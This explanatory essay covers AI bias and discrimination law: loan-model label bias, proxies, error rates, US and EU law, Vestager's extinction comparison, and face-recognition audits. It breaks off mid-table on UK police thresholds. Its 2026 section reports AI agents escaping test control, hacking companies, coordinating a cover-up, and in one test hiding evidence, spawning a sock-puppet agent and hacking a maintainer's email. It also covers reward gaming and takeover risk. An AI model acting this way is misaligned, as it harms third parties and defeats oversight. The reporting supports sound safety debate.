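# Bias and discrimination in AI as a regulatory concern, and what rules on training data can do about it

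## How automated decisions come to discriminate, and what the law calls discrimination

The AI bias that concerns regulators is the tendency of a computer system to give some groups of people worse results than others. The concern is greatest where a system helps make important decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them, or a welfare office investigates them. Most of these systems are predictive models. A developer feeds a program thousands of past cases, the program finds patterns linking facts about each person to what happened later, and an organisation applies those patterns to new people.

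Models trained on past data can reproduce the prejudices of earlier decision makers or of society at large, as *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) argues in response to advocates who have often presented such models as a cure for human prejudice. But "biased data" covers several different faults, which need different fixes. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds photographs of women until the sexes are equal in number, and the detector improves. The other has a model that rates women as weaker job candidates. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the fault lies in the human assessors' scores that the model learns from.

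### A loan model from start to finish

Bias can enter a model through the choice of what it predicts. Suppose a bank wants software to decide who gets a small personal loan. Its records don't directly show who is a good borrower, so the software must predict a recorded outcome instead, called the *label*. The label could be whether a customer defaulted within two years or whether a loan officer approved the application. A model trained on officers' approvals will predict what the officers would have decided, prejudices included. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025), in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, alleged that Earnest Operations had trained its lending models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". The settlement resolved this and several other allegations.

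Suppose the bank chooses to predict default and gathers its old loan files. If its branches were mainly in well-off districts, some groups will hardly appear in the files, and predictions for them will be based on few cases. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a representative sample has this problem, because a group that makes up 5% of customers makes up only 5% of the files. The files also show repayment only for people the bank lent to, so they can't show that an applicant whom an officer wrongly turned away would have repaid.

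Wrong labels in training data can make a model discriminate as much as missing examples, which most people blame first. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately altered the training data of seven public datasets and measured the results on unaltered data. In one dataset, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. When trained with all the women included, it recognised high-earning women 8 percentage points less often than high-earning men. The gap was 9 points with 80% of the women removed and 21 points with all of them removed. It was also 21 points in a separate run that kept all the women but mislabelled a fifth of the high-earning ones as low earners. Across eight pairings of dataset and group, leaving out the disadvantaged group raised the gap significantly in only two.

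The experiment treated the original labels as correct, so it could not detect any prejudice already in them. Also, a model trained only on data about men can perform well for women only where much the same patterns hold for both. Despite these limits, the result is a warning to any regulator that requires only "representative" data.

Even a sensible label can be recorded unevenly. Suppose the bank's collections staff used to phone customers they trusted before entering a missed payment, and entered everyone else's at once. If they trusted one group less, the same behaviour produced more recorded defaults in that group, and the model will learn that its members are risky. Ordinary testing will not catch this, because the bank checks the model's forecasts against old files it held back, and those files have the same slant. For this reason, Barocas (2019) warns in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*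 that a model built on tainted examples looks like a good one by standard methods. More careful record-keeping would not remove what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. If employers have long underpaid a group, for example, its members may really default more often, and accurate records will show that.

### Proxies, and why deletion fails

Deleting a protected characteristic (a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination) from the data rarely prevents discrimination, because other facts about a person reveal the trait. A permitted piece of data that partly reveals a protected characteristic is called a *proxy*. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), writing from the American lender Upstart, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples, and adds that the length of a person's credit history can stand in for age.

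Deleting ethnicity from a bank's data can do little to reduce disparities in lending if postcode is correlated with ethnicity. In a hypothetical city, two districts have 100 loan applicants each. Ethnic minority applicants number 80 in the north and 10 in the south. The bank's records show default rates of 30% for the minority and 10% for everyone else, whatever the reason. If the bank deletes ethnicity but keeps the postcode, its model predicts a default rate of 26% in the north (80 people at 30%, 20 at 10%) and 12% in the south. If the bank then refuses anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20%, it refuses everyone in the north, including 80 of the city's 90 minority applicants (89%) and 20 of the 110 others (18%). Had it used only ethnicity, it would have refused all 90 minority applicants and none of the others.

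Real data can leak as badly. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to guess the protected characteristic from the remaining facts, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is blind guessing and 1 is perfect. For sex in the income data it scored 0.93. For race in a dataset of criminal defendants it managed only 0.69, and there bad labels did far less harm, since the model had little means of telling whose labels were bad. In credit scoring, *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that a model could reconstruct customers' gender from financial variables after every sensitive demographic feature had gone. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) followed gaps between income groups in American consumer loans from 2007 to 2018, and found that much of the original gap came back through the interest rate, a figure in which earlier human judgement was already at work. (Income is not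 usually a protected characteristic, but the mechanism is the same.)

A proxy in the data does not always cause harm. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) distinguish *proxy capacity*, which is how well a piece of data reveals the protected characteristic, from *proxy use*, which is how far the model's predictions depend on that data. Photographs of faces can reveal skin colour, but not every program that processes them uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

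The bank could also delete the proxies, which helps where they are strong. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing facts one by one, bad labels did less damage. But the length of a credit history also helps predict repayment, and the bank would lose that information. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) cites work in which dropping a suspect variable reduced accuracy without necessarily restoring fairness, partly because correlated variables took its place. Sharma proposes altering the variable instead, for instance by trimming very long credit histories so that they no longer point to older applicants.

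Even deciding what counts as a proxy is hard. A rule that banned any fact that identifies a group with 95% certainty, for example, would hardly ever protect a small minority. If the group is half the population, a fact must be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it to reach that certainty. If the group is 3% of the population, Sharma calculates, the fact must be about 614 times as common.

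### Training, the cut-off and new applicants

In training, the program adjusts the weight it gives each fact until its forecasts fit the old files as closely as possible overall. Irregular income may be a warning sign in a salaried customer but normal in a seasonal farm worker. A single weight for everybody will suit the larger group, and Suresh and Guttag count treating different populations as one as a separate source of harm.

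The model gives each applicant a risk score, and the bank picks the cut-off above which it refuses a loan. The bank cannot make this choice from data alone, because it depends on how many good customers the bank is willing to turn away to avoid one bad loan. Suppose the bank knew which of 1,000 applicants from a single group would repay.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
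| Flagged and refused | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Approved | 80 | 680 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of the group that has the outcome in question, is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A "positive" here is a flag for default, so it is bad news for the applicant. Four further rates come out of the table:

- The selection rate, the share of applicants who get the loan, is 760 in 1,000, or 76%.
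- The false positive rate, the share wrongly flagged among people who would repay, is 120 in 800, or 15%.
- The false negative rate, the share the model missed among people who would default, is 80 in 200, or 40%.
- The false discovery rate, the share wrongly flagged among everyone flagged, is 120 in 240, or 50%.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate have the same 120 people in the numerator but different denominators, so the same model's error rate can look low (15%) or high (50%) depending on which one is reported.

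Now suppose the bank raises its cut-off and flags only 120 people, of whom 75 would default. The selection rate goes up to 88% and the false positive rate falls to about 6%, but the false negative rate climbs to 62.5%. A wrong approval can cost the bank most of the loan, while the applicant bears much of the cost of a wrong refusal, so a bank left to itself will tend to set the cut-off low. The setting can also open a gap between groups. If one group's scores bunch just above the line and most other people's lie well clear of it, a shift of two points changes little for the majority and nearly everything for that group. (Once groups differ in base rate, the measures themselves can conflict.)

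Once in use, a model is applied to new applicants, who may not resemble those in its training data. In Suresh and Guttag's example, data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. American lending regulation already addresses this in part. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) directs lenders to review their scoring systems periodically, for instance by checking whether recent applicants still resemble the population on which the system was validated. But this review concerns predictive accuracy, and a system can stay accurate overall while becoming less accurate for a small group.

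The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) warns that bias can grow when a system is retrained on its outputs. In the invented city, the bank refuses everyone in the north, so it gets no new repayment records from there, and the next model has no data showing that some of the refusals were mistakes.

### From bias to discrimination

In statistics, bias means systematic error, which leans in one direction instead of cancelling out, and the term implies no blame. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Auditing the quality of datasets* notes that a consistent lean can even be necessary, as when a social service helps only people on low incomes. A loan model that overstates everyone's risk by five points is statistically biased but does not discriminate against anyone. A model with no systematic error may still discriminate in law if it disadvantages one group more than others and the bank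 cannot justify using it. According to the CDEI, a British government body on data ethics, bias amounts to discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 only when it leads to unfair treatment based on certain protected characteristics.

American law has two main concepts of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* is a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court first applied disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), against a company whose job criteria disproportionately screened out Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance. *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) illustrates the procedure with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. Applicants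 show that the rule excludes far more women than men. The employer answers that workers must reach the shelves. The applicants can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative, such as step stools, would work as well.

European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers race and ethnic origin, defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment "on grounds of racial or ethnic origin". Indirect discrimination is an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest either kind, the respondent must prove there was no breach. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled on a height requirement, treating a police force's 1.70-metre minimum for recruits as indirect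 discrimination against women.

The two pairs of terms match only roughly. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, stress that disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent and direct discrimination does not, so the European concept covers more cases. It also gives defendants almost no room to justify themselves. This matters for proxies, because the Court of Justice has held that refusing someone for being pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy is inseparable from sex. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues argue that a model can also discriminate directly if it relies on data tied closely enough to a protected characteristic. How close the tie must be remains unclear, and they concede that the Court has relied on intuition and has not always been consistent.

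In Europe, an applicant refused by a bank that uses postcodes could argue indirect discrimination, and the bank would have to show that it needed the variable. The CFPB's 2026 rule drops the disparate-impact test from US federal lending regulation, and it covers a neutral variable such as postcode only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group. For goods and services, as Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues explain, the European directives prohibit discrimination only on grounds of race or ethnic origin and sex. They would therefore not cover a loan model that worked badly for disabled or elderly people, though national law can be stricter.

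### Where a regulator can step in

The Council of Europe (2026) recommends preventing discrimination throughout an AI system's life. For the loan model, this can be done at five points: the data, the model, the test, the use and the liability for harm. A *data guardrail* is a rule or technique that governs which data a model learns from, or how its developer checks, filters or weights them. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* makes a legal case for this approach. A developer must ignore protected characteristics to avoid disparate treatment, but must take them into account to avoid disparate impact. Cofone proposes resolving this conflict by altering the data before training. For the bank, that might mean correcting the slanted default records, though this would not fix a badly chosen cut-off.

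Rules on the model restrict its inputs or how it works. The CFPB allows a credit score to use age, provided that it never counts against elderly applicants, but no other protected characteristic. Earnest agreed to stop using the average default rate of an applicant's college, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A testing rule requires someone to compare results across groups, and FRA wants such assessments before a system goes into use and regularly afterwards. Rules on use cover what the organisation does with the score. Nine American agencies, in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), listed design and use as a source of discrimination separate from faulty data, because developers do not always know the setting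 in which others will run their systems. Liability leaves all these choices to the bank and lets the people it refused, or a public authority, sue it over the result. Private claimants must then work out which part of the system harmed them, and the Congressional Research Service reports that disparate-impact cases are difficult to prove.

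## Margrethe Vestager's claim that discrimination is a bigger risk than extinction

In June 2023, shortly before the European Parliament was due to vote on its version of the AI Act, EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager told the BBC that discrimination was a more pressing AI risk than human extinction. The month before, many researchers and company executives had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vestager thought extinction unlikely, according to Global Government Forum's *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief*. She worried more that people would be judged on their race, gender or address instead of being "seen as who they are".

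Vestager gave two examples, a bank using AI to decide on a mortgage and a municipality using it in social services. In either case, she said, nobody should lose out because of "your gender or your colour or your postal code". A postcode is not a protected characteristic, so her remark covered proxies for such characteristics as well as open discrimination.

Vestager asked for "guardrails" around decisions like these, which can affect a person's livelihood. The BBC linked the concern to bias in the internet data used to train many models, but Vestager did not propose a way to filter data. Filtering web pages would probably do little for the mortgage applicant. If a bank trains its credit model on its own loan files, the faults to look for are slanted default records and missing applicants. Internet data matter more for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru,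 who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI research team, argues in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male".

### Why discrimination might come first

Vestager gave an opinion in an interview. Others have made the full argument, which begins with the harm happening now. Alex Hanna, a research director, and Emily Bender, a linguist, make it in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on that over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests and "routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care" among the effects of systems already on the market.

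The harm is also documented. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) recounts how the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud on the basis of AI risk profiles and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. Investigators can count such families and look for the error. Hanna and Bender contrast this with the evidence for dangerous future systems. They call that evidence "junk science", and much of it comes from corporate labs that won't let outsiders examine their training data.

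People harmed by discriminatory AI tend to have little power to resist it. Vestager expected underprivileged citizens to be hurt most, and someone who depends on a benefit can't get it elsewhere. Schneier on Security (2023) observes that many of the people who have warned for years about inequities coded into AI are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, so they often belong to the groups at risk.

Finally, the law can already address discrimination, but it could not compensate anyone after an extinction. Massachusetts, for example, has obtained a settlement from a student lender over its models. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, objects that a focus on controlling future systems "puts intervention way off on the horizon". Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for testing face recognition software, also argues for putting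 present harms first. The argument from existing law is weaker in the United States than it was in 2023, because the federal consumer finance regulator has since dropped the disparate-impact test from its lending rules.

All this makes a good case for regulating discrimination, but it does not show that discrimination is the main harm AI does today. Many people who share Vestager's impatience with talk of extinction are concerned about other harms. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender asks regulators to attend to environmental and labour harms and to damage in education and healthcare. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to data centres and AI weapons. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, on unemployment, surveillance, disinformation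 and the concentration of power. Discrimination plays a part in several of these harms, but ranking it first would need a separate argument, which the usual case for present harms doesn't supply.

### What a "bigger" risk means

A risk can be bigger because it is more certain, more widespread or more severe. Discrimination is certain, since it has already happened, and it reaches far more people today than any attempted AI takeover has. Extinction is more severe and would reach everyone. Vestager's comparison, as reported, was mainly about likelihood, since she considered extinction, unlike discrimination, improbable.

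Which risk is bigger depends on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Risk analysts often multiply the two to get the *expected harm*. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction in the next decade amounts to 8 million expected deaths. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey that asked machine learning researchers about the consequences of human-level AI. The median respondent put the chance of outcomes such as extinction at 5%, which would be 400 million expected deaths.

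Comparing this with discrimination requires some invented numbers. Suppose that for ten years AI systems wrongly refuse 100 million people a year a loan, a job or a benefit because of a protected characteristic, and that 1,000 such refusals are as bad as one death. The billion refusals would then be as bad as a million deaths, and a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction would carry the same expected harm. If each refusal is ten times as bad, the figure is 1 in 800. But if the chance of extinction is 1%, discrimination is the bigger risk only if about a dozen refusals or fewer are as bad as one death. So if the risks are ranked by expected harm, Vestager's claim requires extinction to be very unlikely, not just unlikely.

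A fair objection to this kind of sum is that nobody has measured the probability. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, attach a number to it and make every ordinary problem look trivial. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of AI doomsday, takes the other side. The title refers to its principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should start to take it seriously. Applying this principle doesn't require a precise figure, only a reason to think the probability is above some low threshold.

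A regulator also has to ask how much harm a given rule would prevent. If a rule halved the refusals in the example, it would save the equivalent of 500,000 deaths. A rule against extinction would do as much good by lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 16,000, but nobody could tell whether it had done so, whereas an auditor can count refusals before and after a rule takes effect. This difference seems a better defence of Vestager's priority than the claim that extinction is improbable, because it would still hold if the probability were somewhat higher. It supports regulating discrimination promptly, but doesn't justify ignoring the risk of extinction.

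### How likely a catastrophe looks after 2026

When Vestager spoke, the argument about extinction concerned systems that nobody had built. As late as December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* could still argue that sixty years of research had produced neither *recursive self-improvement* nor *strategic misalignment*, both of which the theory requires. In recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again. In strategic misalignment, a system works towards goals its developers did not intend and plans around their attempts to stop it. The paper treated the "persistent absence" of both as evidence that catastrophe was not near.

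Events undercut that argument within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), outside investigators then found that about 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents planned the attack, and later a cover-up, on message boards they had built without permission. Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

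In November 2026 Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's best-known researchers, argued at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that AI is cause for alarm. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals, deciding what happens on Earth, and being as hard for anyone to stop as the US military would be for a private citizen (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

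Their argument starts from how developers train these systems, which is to reward a model for a high score that is only a stand-in for being helpful. A capable enough model can earn the score in ways its developers never wanted. Christiano cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and hacked a maintainer's email. People caught this agent, but Hinton worries about systems much more intelligent than their supervisors, an arrangement he compared to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

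Christiano also thinks there is little time. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (here, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government) within a year if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano called a takeover in that year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and thought the risk would be higher still if developers raced ahead without precautions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Futrelle reports. A takeover might not cause extinction, but even if only one in ten did, Christiano's figure would mean a 1% chance of extinction within a year, which is 80 times the break-even probability in the invented example.

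Several of the people who argued in 2023 for focusing on present harms still hold that view. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) repeat an earlier book's claim that the evidence for doom scenarios is "thin— we'd say even nonexistent". They also recommend an essay that disputes whether OpenAI's models "escaped containment". The agents in that test did break into another company's systems and try to hide it, which is hard to reconcile with "nonexistent" evidence. Whether this counts as an escape is debatable, as is how much blame belongs to the people who ran the test.

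In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argues that executives market their products as all-powerful while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that they can escape liability under existing laws. Companies may well use warnings of extinction in this way, and regulators should watch for it, but this is little evidence of whether the warnings are true. Marketing is also an unlikely motive for some of the people giving them. Brauner and Chan, who helped to collect signatures for the 2023 statement, point out that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but has said that labs should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" until they can protect them from theft. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that, on joining the board,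 Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

Vestager's judgement that catastrophe was unlikely has become harder to defend. Nobody can calculate a probability from a handful of hacks, and the figures of 10% are personal estimates that could be too high or too low. But a regulator who treated the risk as negligible in late 2026 would have to explain why the incidents don't matter, and in 2023 there was nothing comparable to explain. The events of 2026 don't weaken the other half of her claim, because a welfare office's model discriminates just as much when a different kind of system becomes dangerous.

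### Whether regulators have to choose

The ranking matters only if attention to one risk reduces attention to the other. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that it mostly doesn't, because both risks call for oversight of design, training and use. Legislators could amend laws against today's harms when new dangers appear, and fear of catastrophe could win support for regulation from people who have never cared much about discrimination. One of their examples is *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal abusive outputs, dangerous knowledge and how easily outsiders can manipulate the system.

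Brauner and Chan go further and trace both risks to shared causes. One is competition, which rewards companies for releasing systems before they have tested them properly. Another is that developers don't know how to make a system do exactly what they intend. They cite a hospital program that used the cost of care as a stand-in for patients' need and so discriminated against Black patients. This is the problem of the badly chosen label, and Hinton's complaint about training on human ratings is similar. In both cases, the system becomes good at what the developer can measure instead of what the developer wants. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could also make other existential risks worse.

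The remedies overlap less than the causes do. Correcting a bank's slanted default records does nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking into a server, and the security work Christiano wants, which might take six to twelve months, would not help someone refused a mortgage. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. But both can rely on the same institutions, such as independent auditors with access to the labs and public bodies able to enforce standards. Counting both risks strengthens the case for building these institutions. Kubzansky, chief executive of the philanthropic group Omidyar Network, made a similar point in 2024, saying that both camps want guardrails and that their quarrel is itself a distraction.

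Even compatible aims can compete for attention, so Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated various harms. If the warnings are distracting, people who read about existential risks should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did.

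On the whole, headlines about extinction didn't distract people from AI's immediate harms. The headlines made people more likely to think AI capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, where a negative number would suggest distraction.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
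|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 in the first study remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it goes against the distraction theory. The −0.42 in the second study fits the theory but narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. It did not reappear in the larger third study, where people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

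This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction theory, in which a frightening headline about extinction makes readers forget about bias. But it covers only one short exposure among paid survey participants, two years before AI agents began hacking companies. Participants can also rate two risks highly without having to choose between them, while parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff.

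Extinction may also be a poor theme for winning public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most power to mobilise people. This suggests that a politician looking for a popular AI issue might choose neither extinction nor discrimination.

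There is less evidence on how talk of extinction affects institutions. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites other researchers who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms harder to see. Hanna and Bender give the example of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023, which they say hinted at theoretical apocalypses and neglected real threats. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judged the claim that talk of extinction had drawn legislators away from present harms to be largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems had not fallen and had in some cases grown.

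Events in the EU in June 2023 fit that finding. The risk of extinction from AI was in the headlines, but the draft law before the Parliament still classed AI credit scoring as high risk.

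## Face recognition and a hospital risk score

One obvious guardrail of the kind Vestager wanted is a rule requiring developers to train their systems on better data. Face recognition is a good argument for such a rule. Early commercial programs made far more mistakes on some groups than on others, probably because few of their training photographs showed those groups, and the mistakes have since become much rarer. But a risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care is a good argument against relying on data rules alone. The score put Black patients at a disadvantage because of what it predicted, and fuller records would not have helped them.

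The face programs had *sampling bias*, meaning that the training examples covered some groups less well than others. The hospital score had *label bias*, because the outcome it learned to predict understated one group's needs.

### How missing faces cause mistakes

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares the lists. During training, the developer adjusts the program until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. The program therefore measures whatever best separates the faces in its training set. If few of those faces belong to Black women, it may measure few of the features that distinguish Black women from one another, so it can give two different women nearly the same numbers.

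The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these programs, lists under-representation in the training photographs as one cause of false positives, where a program matches pictures of two different people. False negatives, where it fails to match two pictures of the same person, depend more on the photography, so more training data is not the obvious way to reduce them. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives as examples underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people and cameras not adjusted for very tall people.

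Face data therefore differ from the income data, from which Ceccon and colleagues could leave out most of the women with little harm. The measurements that help tell apart faces within one group may not work for faces in another.

### *Gender Shades* and the tests that followed

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. This is easier than recognising a particular person, but both kinds of program learn from photographs in the same way. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one test set then in use and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one of these sets, so a program could fail on many of them and still get a high overall score.

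Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and that together covered a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three grades as darker. The table shows the share of faces that each program got wrong in 2017.

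| Program | Everyone | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

An error rate of a third is very poor, since tossing a coin would get half the faces wrong. Averages by sex or skin colour alone would have hidden how bad it was. Face++, a Chinese program, did better on darker men than on any other group but misclassified more than a third of darker women.

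Picture quality could have explained some of this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by testing South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members varied widely in skin colour. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Picture quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study could not show that the training data caused the errors, because the companies did not disclose the data. Skin colour itself may not have been the cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training photographs.

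Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker women, respectively. Bad publicity seems to have pushed the companies that received it to improve. The speed of the improvement also suggests that the task had never been especially hard, though an outside test can't show how much of the gain came from new photographs rather than other changes.

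In 2019, NIST studied 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, so scores from different algorithms cannot be compared directly. Privacy SOS explains that the researchers therefore set each algorithm to make false matches at the same rate for white men, such as 1 in 10,000, and then measured how it performed on other groups at that setting. Most of the algorithms did worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces. NIST stressed that the results varied with the algorithm, its use and the data.

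Where a developer works seems to matter too. A 2011 study by Phillips and colleagues, cited in *Gender Shades*, found that Western systems tended to do better on Western faces and Asian systems on Asian faces. This supports the training-data explanation, if developers mostly collect local faces. *Gender Shades* could not test the idea properly, because its photos came from six parliaments that were all African or European.

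These results are old, and so is the software tested. NIST still runs the tests and last updated its table of differences between groups in March 2025. It now compares pictures of strangers who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth, and who are therefore the hardest to tell apart. The British police use software from Cognitec. Its false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in a 2024 one, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The improvement is large, but NIST sets each algorithm to make false matches in only 0.003% of comparisons overall, so the rate for these women was still more than 160 times the overall rate. In slides with data up to 2026, NIST's Grother calls the general progress "broad durable gains" and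 lists the use of old algorithms as a risk.

### The threshold in British police searches

Britain's police were running that risk. When they have a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a doorbell camera, they can compare it with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. They do so about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software returns a list of possible matches, which a trained operator and then an investigator must check. In late 2025 the police were still using a Cognitec version released in 2020.

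The Home Office commissioned a test of this version and published the results on 4 December 2025. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers photographed 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. They searched for these volunteers among roughly 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of white, Black and Asian people and of men and women. The database contained the right person in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match the software returned was wrong.

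When the right person was there, the software almost always ranked them top. But it ranks somebody top even when the right person is missing, so users can set a *threshold*, the lowest similarity score that counts as a possible match. The table shows the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, everyone | Wrong match, white women | Wrong match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
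| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
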